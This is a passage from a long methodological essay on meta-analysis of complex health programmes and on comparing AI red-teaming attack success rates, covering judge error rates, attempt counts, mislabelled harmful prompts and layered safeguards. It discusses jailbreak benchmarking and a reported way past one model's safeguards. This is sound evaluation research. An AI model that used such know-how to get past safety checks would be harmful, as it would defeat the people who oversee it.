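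The prediction interval depends heavily on the assumption that effects are normally distributed, and it applies only to a site similar to those in the trials. With few trials it can be much too wide or too narrow, so Cochrane encourages its use only when there are about five or more. The model also cannot separate real differences between programmes from differences in how badly the trials were run. If most of the trials are biased in the same direction, both the average and the prediction interval will be wrong.

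### What I² measures

Many reviews report heterogeneity as I², the percentage of the variation between observed results that comes from differences in the true effects rather than from chance. Cochrane's software calculates it as τ²/(τ² + s²), where s² is the typical variance due to chance within a trial. I² doesn't show how far apart the true effects are.

In the invented example with ten trials, I² is 77%. If each trial had a quarter as many patients, s² would be four times as large and I² would fall to 46%. With ten times as many patients, I² would rise to 97%. The true effects vary by the same amount in all three cases. A reviewer who treated a low I² as permission to pool would therefore pool most readily when the trials were small and uninformative.

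In Cochrane's rough guide, an I² of 0% to 40% "might not be important" and one of 75% to 100% is considerable. The bands in between overlap on purpose, because the importance of a given value also depends on the size and direction of the effects. I² is very uncertain when there are few studies. τ and the prediction interval are more useful for choosing a programme, since they are on the same scale as the effect.

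### Watching patients take their tuberculosis drugs

The trials of directly observed tuberculosis treatment show how hard it is to act on heterogeneity after finding it. *Directly observed therapy for treating tuberculosis* (Volmink and Garner, 2008) reports a risk ratio for cure of 1.02 overall, from four trials with 1,603 participants, and 1.10 for observation at home, from three trials with 1,365. A ratio above 1 favours observation. According to Shepperd and colleagues, I² was 64% overall and still 53% among the home trials, so grouping the trials by place left much of the variation unexplained.

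The home interval (1.02 to 1.18) excludes 1 and the overall interval (0.86 to 1.21) does not, but this is very little evidence that observation works at home and fails elsewhere. The two results come largely from the same patients, and the overall interval contains the whole of the home interval. Cochrane warns against comparing subgroups by their statistical significance, because one subgroup may have more data. A proper analysis tests the difference between the subgroups directly.

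The narrow interval for home observation may also be partly due to the choice of model. Volmink and Garner used a fixed-effect model unless a test for heterogeneity gave a P value of 0.1 or less. With three trials, an I² of 53% corresponds to a P value of about 0.12, so the home trials would have fallen just within the range for the fixed-effect model, while the overall result came from a random-effects model. If the three trials were equally precise, a random-effects interval for home observation would run from roughly 0.99 to 1.22, which includes 1, the value for no effect. Cochrane now says that reviewers should never choose between the models based on such a test.

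Even the comparator is unclear. The review's abstract says the 1.10 compares home with clinic observation, whereas Shepperd and colleagues say it compares home observation with patients taking the drugs unobserved. Shepperd and colleagues are probably right, because the review's list of analyses includes cure by location only under the comparison with unobserved treatment. If so, a policymaker who read only the abstract would have misunderstood what was compared.

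Later evidence gave the home result little support. Karumbi and Garner (2015), in *Directly observed therapy for treating tuberculosis*, updated the review and found a risk ratio for cure of 1.08 (0.91 to 1.27) across five trials. They concluded that observation had not solved the problem of patients failing to take their drugs. They also grouped the trials by how closely clinics monitored the patients in the control group. This difference in the comparator could explain some of the variation as well as location does. With only five trials, an analyst is unlikely to be able to tell the two explanations apart.

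*Home-Based and Facility-Based Directly Observed Therapy of Tuberculosis Treatment under Programmatic Conditions* adds data from 4,835 patients in urban Tanzania. Treatment succeeded slightly less often among patients observed at home than among those observed at a clinic (risk ratio 0.94, from 0.92 to 0.97). The study did not randomise patients, and those who preferred home observation may have been sicker to begin with. This evidence against home observation is weak, but it is a reason not to base a national policy on three trials.

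Subgroup analyses can mislead in most reviews of complex programmes because reviewers have only a handful of studies, which differ in many ways at once. The more features reviewers try, the more likely one of them is to match the results by luck. Higgins, López-López and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesising quantitative evidence in systematic reviews of complex health interventions*, advise reviewers to name a few plausible sources of variation in advance. An explanation proposed after seeing the results is a hypothesis that still needs to be tested in a new trial.

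### Asking what happens instead of what works

Some critics think reviewers need a different question rather than a better analysis of the average. In *Time to rethink the systematic review catechism?*, Petticrew (2015) argues that reviewers of complex social programmes usually shouldn't ask whether a programme works. The answer implies that it works everywhere or nowhere, and the evidence is generally too sparse and varied to support either conclusion. He suggests asking what happened when people introduced the programme in different places and populations, and how those effects came about. A decision maker could then judge how the programme is likely to work in a new setting.

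Petticrew's argument is partly about what reviews are for. He thinks the current model treats a review as a hypothesis test, so reviewers look for as much high-quality evidence as possible and then report that it is "weak" or "mixed". Readers learn little from this because they could have guessed it beforehand. He prefers a Bayesian view, in which each piece of evidence shifts a decision maker's beliefs and a study can be useful without settling the question.

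This changes which studies belong in a review. Petticrew cites a review of ways to promote walking and cycling, in which researchers had tested simple measures such as leaflets in randomised trials but had used observational methods for larger ones such as better transport services. A reviewer who accepted only trials would have compared only the simple measures and left out the policies that might matter most. He also thinks interviews can be enough to establish that an effect exists, though measuring its size still requires numbers. In one housing review, for example, tenants who had moved from flats to houses said in interviews that they felt safer.

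Petticrew's dispute with meta-analysis is smaller than it first appears. A prediction interval already summarises what has happened across settings, and analysts can fit the random-effects model by Bayesian methods, which take better account of the uncertainty in τ. Petticrew mainly adds the demand that reviewers explain the variation. His case is weaker on outcomes. He accepts that naming a few primary outcomes in advance limits data dredging, but says that reviewers can drop the restriction if they aren't testing a hypothesis. That seems too lenient, because a decision maker who reads that sleep improved in one town and school attendance in another still needs to know whether the programme caused those changes, and how many other outcomes the researchers looked at.

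Petticrew thinks the simple question is still appropriate when there are many trials and people need a simple answer, and he considers transparent methods non-negotiable in any review. *Implications of a complexity perspective for systematic reviews and guideline development* (Petticrew, Knai and colleagues, 2019) is more cautious still, and recommends adding complexity only where it makes a review more useful to the people deciding.

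### Realist review

Geoff Wong, in his reply to Shepperd and colleagues, goes further than Petticrew. He argues that a well-understood drug acts on people in a fairly regular way, whereas a complex programme consists of people trying to get other people to do things. What they do depends on their circumstances, so repeating the programme will produce different results. Wong calls these results "demi-regular", meaning that patterns recur but not reliably enough to count as laws.

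Realist review is a method for finding and explaining those patterns. Reviewers start with a theory that is more general than a description of one clinic but less general than a theory of society. They compare it with what happened in each study, revise it, and go through the studies again. They aim to explain how and why a programme works, for whom, in what circumstances and to what extent. Shepperd and colleagues mention a realist review of school feeding programmes that identified the processes behind the successful ones.

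A good explanation of why discharge programmes work would be more useful to a hospital choosing one than a pooled estimate. If home visits prevent readmissions because nurses notice mistakes with medicines, a hospital whose pharmacists already check every prescription can expect a smaller benefit, which an average could not show. Aziz Sheikh makes a similar point about a telephone review service for people with asthma that he had helped to study. The service depended on electronic health records and on a system that rewarded doctors for regular reviews, so a country without these could not expect the same result. Sheikh would give the quantitative analysis less emphasis but still keep it alongside the theory.

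In a realist review, the reviewers revise the theory until it fits the studies. The theory may then be a real explanation or merely a good description of a few results, and reviewers can't tell which from the studies that shaped it. Subgroup analyses devised after the results are known have the same defect, though a reader can at least count the comparisons. Theory doesn't always help reviewers sort programmes, either. Shepperd and colleagues report that reviewers of programmes to help young people stop smoking tried to group them by theory and failed, because the programmes were complex and drew on several psychological theories at once. Wong's method would be much more convincing if reviewers used the finished theory to predict the results of trials they hadn't yet seen.

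### The case for a broad average

Critics say that broad reviews mix apples and oranges. Thomas and colleagues report that Gene Glass, one of the inventors of meta-analysis, accepted the description and replied that "comparing apples to apples is trivial". Cochrane says that mixing them is reasonable if the question is about fruit. For example, reviewers pool trials of different drugs from one class to find out whether the class works.

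A broad review can also test how general an effect is, which a narrow one can't. Higgins and colleagues describe a review of 195 studies on promoting breastfeeding in health services, homes, communities, workplaces and public policy. The reviewers first combined all the studies, then examined how the effects varied between rich and poor countries and between urban and rural areas. They concluded that programmes should operate in a combination of settings. It would have been hard to reach that conclusion from five separate reviews, each covering one setting.

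Splitting the evidence also reduces statistical power. If ten trials tested a programme whose true risk ratio was 0.82 in every trial, each with a standard error of 0.15 on the log scale, only about three would find a statistically significant benefit. A reader who counted successes would conclude that the programme usually fails. If the pooled estimate equalled the true effect, its confidence interval would be about 0.75 to 0.90. Higgins and colleagues note that counting significant results has poor statistical properties, but readers are likely to do it when reviewers report ten separate results and no average.

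Refusing to pool also gives reviewers more freedom to reach the conclusion they prefer. Thomas and colleagues list as a disadvantage of narrow reviews that reviewers could choose the scope to produce the result they want. *Does directly observed therapy improve tuberculosis treatment?* compares four systematic reviews of observed treatment and shows how much the choice of studies can matter even when reviewers have no such intention. In one review, four randomised trials gave no convincing evidence of a benefit, while eight observational studies suggested one. Another review concluded from one randomised trial and two quasi-experimental studies that observation improves cure. Pooling didn't prevent this disagreement, but explicit inclusion criteria made its source easy to see.

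The history of the Cochrane tuberculosis reviews supports the other side. Volmink and Garner originally put every method of encouraging patients to take their drugs into a single review, from reminders and counselling to cash payments and written contracts. They found that they couldn't consider why a method worked in some circumstances and not others, so they divided the work into separate reviews. Even after the split, "directly observed therapy" was an ambiguous label. Some American programmes of that name included housing, food tokens and jail for patients who refused treatment. Volmink and Garner suspected that such extras explained the good results in observational studies. Several later trials set out to isolate the effect of observation itself, and their disappointing result would have been hidden by a pooled estimate for the whole bundle.

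Another argument for averaging is that, according to Cochrane, programmes rarely help one group and harm another. If effects differ only in size, acting on the average won't do harm. This is more reassuring for drugs than for programmes whose content changes from site to site, such as the electronic prescribing systems for children, where three of 20 trials had harmful results.

Writing a narrower PICO for each synthesis settles part of the dispute, because one review can then address both broad and narrow questions. In *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped*, McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024) consider an overall average useful when programmes differ only slightly, for instance in the length of a brief alcohol counselling session. For larger differences they recommend considering separate groups, but warn that each may contain too few studies. They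 cite a review of hip protectors for older people that made separate comparisons for care homes and the community. Analysts can also estimate the effect of each component if they make assumptions about how the components combine.

### How reviewers decide in practice

Because the advice conflicts, much depends on the reviewers' judgement. For *Meta-analysis, complexity, and heterogeneity* (2016), Lorenc, Felix and colleagues interviewed 19 experienced researchers, mostly in the UK, from fields including public health, economics, psychology and software engineering. The interviewees said they considered how similar the programmes and participants were, how good the statistics were and whether the outcome measures were interpretable. Hardly anyone could name a threshold. One estimated that a meta-analysis needs at least ten studies, which would rule out every tuberculosis result above.

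The interviewees disagreed about what a review should deliver. An economist thought that in most policy settings it would be an improvement if people just understood the average effect. A researcher in environmental science said that people often want to know why the effect varies. Another interviewee complained of questions so narrow that "nobody's interested in the answer any longer". Two described a split between researchers associated with Cochrane, who often decline to pool varied results, and those associated with the Campbell Collaboration, a similar organisation for social policy, who use regression to explain the variation. One worried about being "steamrollered" into inappropriate analyses, while the other thought reviewers had a duty to plan for heterogeneity instead of giving up on the synthesis.

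Lorenc and colleagues found that the researchers mostly discussed statistical choices separately from the purpose of the review. The study was small and relied on what reviewers say they do, which may differ from their actual practice. But it suggests that two competent teams could look at the same trials and disagree on whether to publish an average, without either team stating the reason for its decision.

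### When an average over unlike programmes is useful

An average is most useful to someone whose decision covers the whole group. If a health ministry funds discharge programmes at hundreds of hospitals, and each hospital designs its own, the ministry will get something close to the average effect. In the invented example, it could expect fewer readmissions overall, even though about a fifth of the hospitals would do worse. But a single hospital choosing a particular programme needs the prediction interval and any evidence about which versions do better.

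The mix of programmes in the trials should also resemble the mix that people will use. The weights in a meta-analysis depend on the precision of the trials, not on how common each version is in practice. Suppose an intensive programme cuts readmissions by 40% and a light version does nothing. If eight of ten equally weighted trials tested the intensive version, the pooled risk ratio would be about 0.66. If eight in ten hospitals then adopted the cheaper, light version, the average risk ratio across those hospitals would be about 0.9. The pooled estimate would summarise the trials accurately but overstate the benefit to the health service.

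It is safer to pool trials whose programmes differ than trials whose comparators or outcomes differ. Averaging the results of several ways of planning a discharge gives an effect of discharge planning in general. But if some trials compare it with no planning and others with a slightly older form of planning, the average has no clear meaning, because it mixes the effect of having a plan with the effect of improving one. Cochrane warns that pooling can mislead when trials use different forms of control, and an average of AI safety results would have the same problem if each deployment had a different comparator.

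Reviewers should also pool versions only if they have no strong reason, before seeing the results, to expect them to behave very differently. Thomas and colleagues regard uncritical pooling as questionable when there is good biological or sociological evidence of such differences. For example, a prescribing system that ignores a child's weight is an obvious candidate for separate analysis. If the results still point in opposite directions, reviewers can show the individual trials without an average, or publish the average with its prediction interval and say plainly that some sites may be worse off.

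## When can two AI safety scores be compared?

Comparing or averaging safety results from different deployments makes sense only if the results measure the same thing. Most published comparisons use the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals that testers achieved against a system, according to a judge. The judge may be a person, a set of rules or another AI model. This kind of testing is called red teaming because the testers act as attackers. Attack success rates for two systems often estimate different quantities, so a system that scores 5% may not be safer than one that scores 20%.

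### What a score is supposed to estimate

ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline for drug trials, defines an estimand as a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial aims to measure. The estimator is the method used to calculate that effect, and the estimate is the resulting number. Two trials of the same drug can use the same estimator but have different estimands, for example if one follows patients for longer.

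To specify an estimand, researchers state the treatments they are comparing, the patients, the variable they measure in each patient, and the summary they use to compare groups, such as a ratio of risks. They also state how they handle intercurrent events, which are events after the start of treatment, such as a switch to another drug, that change what later measurements mean. Remiro‐Azócar (2022), in *Some considerations on target estimands for health technology assessment*, points out that PICO omits the summary and intercurrent events, and proposes adding both under the name PICOSI. *Treatment switching in evidence synthesis in oncology* similarly objects that, in meta-analyses of cancer trials, a PICO question leaves it unclear how to account for patients who switched.

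AI safety packages have intercurrent events too, such as Fable 5's fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, though this parallel is an inference because ICH wrote its guideline for medicines. A tester could judge whichever answer the user ends up with (a treatment policy strategy, in ICH's terms), count the block as a failed attack (a composite strategy), or ask what Fable 5 would have written if nothing had stopped it (a hypothetical strategy). The same requests could produce a different attack success rate under each strategy. ICH warns that comparing or combining results without specifying the estimand behind each one could be misleading.

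Some researchers have begun to apply the idea to AI tests. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also include the uncertainty from having picked those particular questions.

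A score also depends on the mix of tasks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) distinguishes success on the mix that testers used from success on a stated target mix. Suppose a package lets through 1% of attacks about biology and 20% of attacks about fraud. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the attack success rate is 10.5%. If nine in ten real attacks are about fraud and the rest are about biology, the rate in use is about 18%. The paper also stresses that testers are measuring a whole configuration, including the prompts, tools, stopping rule and budget, so a claim about the model alone needs tests of several configurations.

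### The argument from clinical trials

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) make the most developed case against careless comparison in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They begin with an imaginary trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on standard care. These percentages describe the people in the trial. Researchers must infer something about patients outside the trial to say that the treatment improves survival. Calling it superior also requires deciding that three-year survival is the right measure, when side effects or cost might matter too.

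Now suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care. The comparison would be invalid however many patients took part, because more people are alive after two years than after three, whichever treatment they receive. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-teaming researchers often make this kind of comparison without noticing. A significance test doesn't help, because it accounts for chance, not for a poor choice of what to compare.

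They propose two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the two estimands as evidence for the claim. Measurement validity means that each reported rate is a good measurement of its estimand. Coherence comes first because measuring two estimands precisely doesn't help if they shouldn't be compared.

To make an estimand explicit, they use a threat model with three parts:

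- The success criterion defines which responses count as undesirable, as an ideal expert would decide. The judge in an actual test only approximates it.
- The distribution of goals specifies what attackers are trying to obtain and how common each goal is. The test prompts are a sample that should represent it.
- The conditions cover the attackers' resources, information and constraints, including whether they can prepare an attack on the target system itself.

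For a safety package, a threat model might specify that an attack succeeds if the response gives real help with fraud, that attackers' goals occur in the proportions the company's monitors have observed, and that attackers get ten tries per goal through the public app. If a company published this with its attack success rate, readers could see whether a competitor's rate measured the same thing.

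A measure can be explicitly defined and still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this definition perfectly, but the resulting rate wouldn't measure safety.

### Any success in 392 tries

Most language models can give different responses to the same request, so testers have to decide when a goal counts as achieved. They might generate one response and judge it, or generate many and count the goal as achieved if any response succeeds. Both results are called "attack success rate".

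If each try has a chance p of success, independently of the others, then K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance that at least one of 392 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. A tester who counted only the first response would report 1% for the same system and the same attack.

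Chouldechova and colleagues found this difference behind a published comparison of two attack methods, which gave success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 against one model. The higher rate came from 392 responses per goal and the lower one from a single response. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 responses, and the judge assessed only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this as counting any success, because the selection step lowered the rate only modestly in their own experiments. If every goal were equally hard, a 0.56% chance of success per response would produce a rate of 0.89 when any success in 392 tries counts. The method with the higher score may still be better, but the two figures aren't enough to tell. Counting any success in 392 tries for both methods would have been fairer.

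The number of tries matters for the baseline too. A study of 17 attack methods allowed each about 50 tries per goal, but sent the unmodified requests only once. On one model, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests to the same model 50 times each, with a setting that made its responses highly varied, 83% succeeded at least once. The best method in the original study had scored 88%, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the attack methods' apparent advantage probably came from the extra tries.

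The success rate for one try can't be converted into the rate for many tries without knowing how the chance of success varies between goals. Suppose attacks on one system always succeed for 10% of goals and never for the rest. Its rate is 10% after one try or a hundred. If attacks on a second system have a 2% chance of success per try for every goal, its rate rises from 2% after one try to about 87% after a hundred. Which system is safer depends on how many times an attacker can try. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they varied how random one model's responses were. As randomness increased, the success rate per response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries kept rising.

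Counting an attack as successful if any try works makes sense when attackers can repeat a request as often as they like. But if a package suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, a test with 392 tries and no suspensions would omit one of its components. The number of tries should therefore match what the deployment allows.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Even if two tests have the same estimand, an unreliable judge can make equally safe systems look different. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes then contribute TPR·α to the measured rate, and failures contribute FPR·(1 − α):

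measured rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true success rate of 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. Suppose each system gives 100 responses, of which 50 are real successes. For the first system, the judge's TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30, so it counts 45 real successes and 15 failures as successes, and the measured rate is 0.60. For the second, TPR is 0.76 and FPR is 0.16, so it counts 38 real successes and 8 failures, and the measured rate is 0.46. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. Such a gap can appear even when the same judge scores both systems with the same overall accuracy.

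In practice, judges treat systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one kind of harmless response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. In the same study, with a rule-based judge, one attack method had a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

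If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for both systems, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with the error rates estimated from a sample of responses that people have labelled. Estimating the error rates once and using them for every system can be worse than no correction, although it saves money on labelling. In the example, averaging the two judges' rates gives a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. The "corrected" results would then be about 0.62 and 0.38, a gap of 23 points.

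*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this happens with real data. It uses two models' answers to exam-style questions rather than safety tests, but the same equation applies. On biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but raw scores from two AI judges placed it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates increased those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. A different method, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly placed the more accurate model ahead but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

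Fiedler suggests reporting TPR − FPR for each system as a warning sign. The correction is unstable when this difference is small, and using the same error rates for all systems is unsafe when the difference varies between them. Fiedler acknowledges that this check can miss problems. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, TPR − FPR is 0.60 for both systems, so the check would give no warning. Testers should therefore report both error rates for each system.

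### "Harmful" prompts that break no rule

A judge can only assess responses to the prompts that testers chose, and some of those prompts may be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the 160 prompts from the study of 17 attack methods. That study's researchers had written ten prompts for each of 16 categories, based on the usage policies of large AI companies. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the prompts succeeded on the first try without any attack, and in some categories 80% to 94% did. Either the models were very unsafe or some of the prompts weren't harmful. One prompt in the "adult content" category asked how adult websites' paid subscriptions work.

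The team then checked the ten prompts on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt, been borderline for seven, and been clearly allowed for two. Prompts often asked whether the model could do something without asking it to do it, or left out details the model would need. The original study had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban, a conclusion that Chouldechova and colleagues call misleading. Their check covers only ten prompts and relies on their own reading of the policy, so it can't show how common the problem is in other test sets.

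Harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful add noise to a comparison of safety packages and bias it towards packages that refuse more. For example, a package that answers a harmless question about campaign emails scores worse than one that refuses it. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology safeguards to stop fewer harmless requests, the change could have looked like a loss of safety on a test set with many mislabelled prompts.

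Comparisons between categories have a similar weakness. If attacks succeed more often for adult content than for hate speech, the model may be weaker on adult content, or the researchers may have written easier prompts for that category. Chouldechova and colleagues think such a comparison is reasonable when the prompts represent what users send, because the two rates then describe how often each kind of failure happens in use.

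### How far procedural choices change the conclusions

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested how much these choices matter. They ran eight attack methods against three small models with public weights, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests. They judged the results in three ways. Keyword matching counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. A classifier trained on human preferences between responses gave each response a risk score. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, followed written instructions to rate whether each response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

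One method succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to keyword matching, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3-30B. It ranked first of the eight methods under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 had only translated the request. Such a response contains no refusal, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. For another method, the classifier found no successes while Qwen3-30B found a 37.3% success rate, so the classifier was not always the more lenient of the two.

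Changing the number and arrangement of tries also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, one method scored 32% with a single response per goal, and another scored 64% with up to 25. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each method up to five responses, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. They note that the second method also lost some of its separate starting points, so the number of responses doesn't explain the whole reversal.

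In a further experiment, they sent the 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% according to all three judges. With a hundred, it was 100% according to keyword matching, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to Qwen3-30B. One researcher read the responses and informally estimated the rate at roughly 42%. Some of the increase is therefore probably real, and a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. But repeated tries also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge with a 1% false-positive rate made independent errors, it would wrongly count about 39.5% of goals as achieved after 50 failed tries at each.

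These reversals concern attack methods, and the ranking of the models was more stable. Averaging the published results over the eight methods gives the following attack success rates:

| Model | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 2-7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order by how easy they were to attack, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the judge. Vicuna's rate is about twice Llama 2's under the first two judges and nearly five times as high under the third. So a comparison of systems may still be sound despite a poor judge if one team tests them all in the same way and the differences are large. Comparing figures from different teams, or figures only a few points apart, is much riskier.

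Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their experiment. They didn't repeat the full set of tests to measure how much the results vary by chance, and nobody had checked Qwen3-30B's accuracy as a judge on this task. Some of the attack methods also used Qwen3-30B, which may have helped them produce responses that it would rate highly. The tested models are small and two are old, and the study didn't test a full safety package with classifiers and account rules. The experiment shows that procedural choices can reverse a conclusion, but not how often they do so in tests of current commercial systems.

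### Matching the failures to PICO

Neither Chouldechova and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues use PICO. The table below assigns their findings to PICO elements by inference, and some of the assignments are debatable. It treats a safety package as the intervention, and attackers' requests, skills and access as the population.

| PICO letter | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The test prompts don't represent harmful requests | Of ten "political" prompts, one clearly broke the policy |
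| Intervention | One name covers several configurations | Fable 5's safeguards in June and in August |
| Comparator | The baseline gets fewer tries | Unmodified requests score 31% with one try and 83% with 50 |
| Outcome | The counting rules differ | 0.89 from 392 responses, 0.31 from one |
| Outcome | The judge's error rates differ between systems | Measured rates of 0.60 and 0.46, both truly 0.50 |

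The comparator row best fits studies of attack methods, where the intervention would be the attack. When evaluating a package, the equivalent mistake would be to test the protected model with a few tries and the unprotected model with many.

The outcome causes the most trouble here, whereas in health trials the comparator is usually the least detailed entry. "Attack success rate" would be an acceptable outcome in a PICO question, but it would fit both 0.89 and 0.31. It is as vague as "medication errors" in the trials of electronic prescribing. A fuller outcome entry would include the success criterion, the number of tries, the rule for combining them and the judge's error rates on each system. Even this would not determine how to count a request that a fallback model answered, so Remiro‐Azócar's two extra letters would also be useful for safety packages.

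### Finding problems and measuring rates

Many red teamers could reply that they are looking for failures so that somebody can fix them, not trying to measure a rate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes red teaming as adversarial and not representative of a population. Skilled red teamers go straight to the weak points, so their success rate depends on their skill and is a poor guide to ordinary use. When Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic didn't need to know what share of attacks would succeed before it trained a new classifier.

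Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. They describe such work as a kind of "existence proof", which can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for, and they criticise only success rates that people might compare. The reply therefore defends red teaming well, but it is a weak defence of many published numbers. A company that announces that a new package has cut the attack success rate from 20% to 5% is making a claim about measurement, whatever the testers intended.

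Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, replies instead that safety tests can support some measured claims, and that testers can calculate which ones. Kaur agrees with the critics that a harm rate belongs to the whole test procedure and not to the model alone, but disagrees that benchmarks are nearly worthless. Suppose 520 independent prompts produce no harmful response. This result is about 14 times as likely if the true harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, so it hardly helps to distinguish those two rates.

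Kaur also explains why a high attack success rate doesn't make a test good. If an attack works 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe systems, testers can't use its result to distinguish them. If it works 90% of the time on unsafe systems but 10% of the time on safe ones, even a single trial is very informative. To compare two packages, testers therefore need attacks that a better package would stop.

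For rare and severe harms, testers may be unable to compare rates. If a package gives no harmful response to 520 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Two packages with this result could differ a hundredfold in how often they fail. If testers then found a reproducible failure in one of them, they would know that it can fail in that way, but they could not conclude that the other was safer unless they had searched it just as hard.

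## Can a package's effect be predicted from its components?

A developer who has tested six safeguards one at a time would like to calculate how well they will work together, because testing every combination takes a long time. Reviewers of health programmes want to make the same calculation from other people's trials. Their usual method assumes that the effects of the components add up, which sometimes gives a reasonable estimate but needs more evidence than most fields have. In a 2026 experiment on layered AI safeguards, separate tests predicted the result of the whole package badly.

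### Adding up the parts

Suppose a programme to lower blood pressure has two components. Component A alone changes blood pressure by −10 points and component B alone by −6. If the effects are additive, the two together should change it by −16. Researchers then test both together and find −11. The interaction is the difference between the actual result and the sum:

−11 − (−10 − 6) = +5

Since lower blood pressure is better, an interaction of +5 means that the components partly duplicate each other. B's effect therefore depends on whether the patient already receives A: it lowers blood pressure by one point in patients who do and by six in those who don't. A negative interaction would mean that the components reinforce each other.

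Petropoulou, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021), in *A review of methods for addressing components of interventions in meta-analysis*, give the example of a weight-loss programme of diet and exercise. A trial that compares the whole programme with usual care would give only the combined effect, −11. To separate the effects of diet and exercise, researchers need a trial that also tests each part by itself, or other trials that have already done so.

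Network meta-analysis compares three or more treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. If one trial compares X with a placebo and another compares Y with a placebo, the difference between their results estimates the effect of X relative to Y. The standard version treats every combination of components as a separate treatment, so it doesn't use the information that "A plus B" contains A. *Mixed Treatment Comparison Meta-Analysis of Complex Interventions* (Welton, Caldwell and colleagues, 2009) introduced models that do, and broke down psychological programmes for people with heart disease into components such as education, behavioural therapy and support.

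The method is now called component network meta-analysis. Rücker, Petropoulou and Schwarzer (2019), in *Network meta‐analysis of multicomponent interventions*, added it to a free software package and described the main choice, which is between an additive model and an interaction model. In the additive model, each component has one effect, and a programme's effect is the sum of these effects. In an interaction model, analysts add a term for any pair of components whose combined effect they expect to differ from the sum. In the blood pressure example, that term would be +5. If they add every interaction that the trials allow them to estimate, the result is the standard version.

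Under the additive model, components that appear on both sides of a comparison cancel out. A trial of A+B+C against A+B therefore estimates the effect of C, and a trial of A+B+C against A+B+D estimates the difference between C and D.

Assuming that component effects add together can link trials that have no treatment in common. Suppose one trial compares A with B+C and another compares B with A+C. If a, b and c are the components' effects, the trials estimate a − b − c and b − a − c. Adding the two results gives −2c. If the results are +1 and +5, then c is −3, although neither trial tested C by itself. But suppose A and C duplicate each other, so that their combined effect is a + c + 4. Then the true effect of C is −5, and the error can't be detected from the two trials.

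### Where the additive model helps and where it may not

Rücker and colleagues tried the models on 93 trials of treatments for depression. One small trial, with 34 patients, had tested face-to-face cognitive behavioural therapy together with an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant. Largely because of this trial, the standard analysis gave the combination an implausibly large odds ratio of 30.86 for improvement compared with placebo (95% confidence interval 4.94 to 192.81). The additive model adds effects on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to multiplying odds ratios. Multiplying the odds ratio for the therapy, 2.31, by the one for the SSRI, 1.69, gave 3.91 (2.32 to 6.59). The additive model corrected the implausible estimate by using information from many larger trials.

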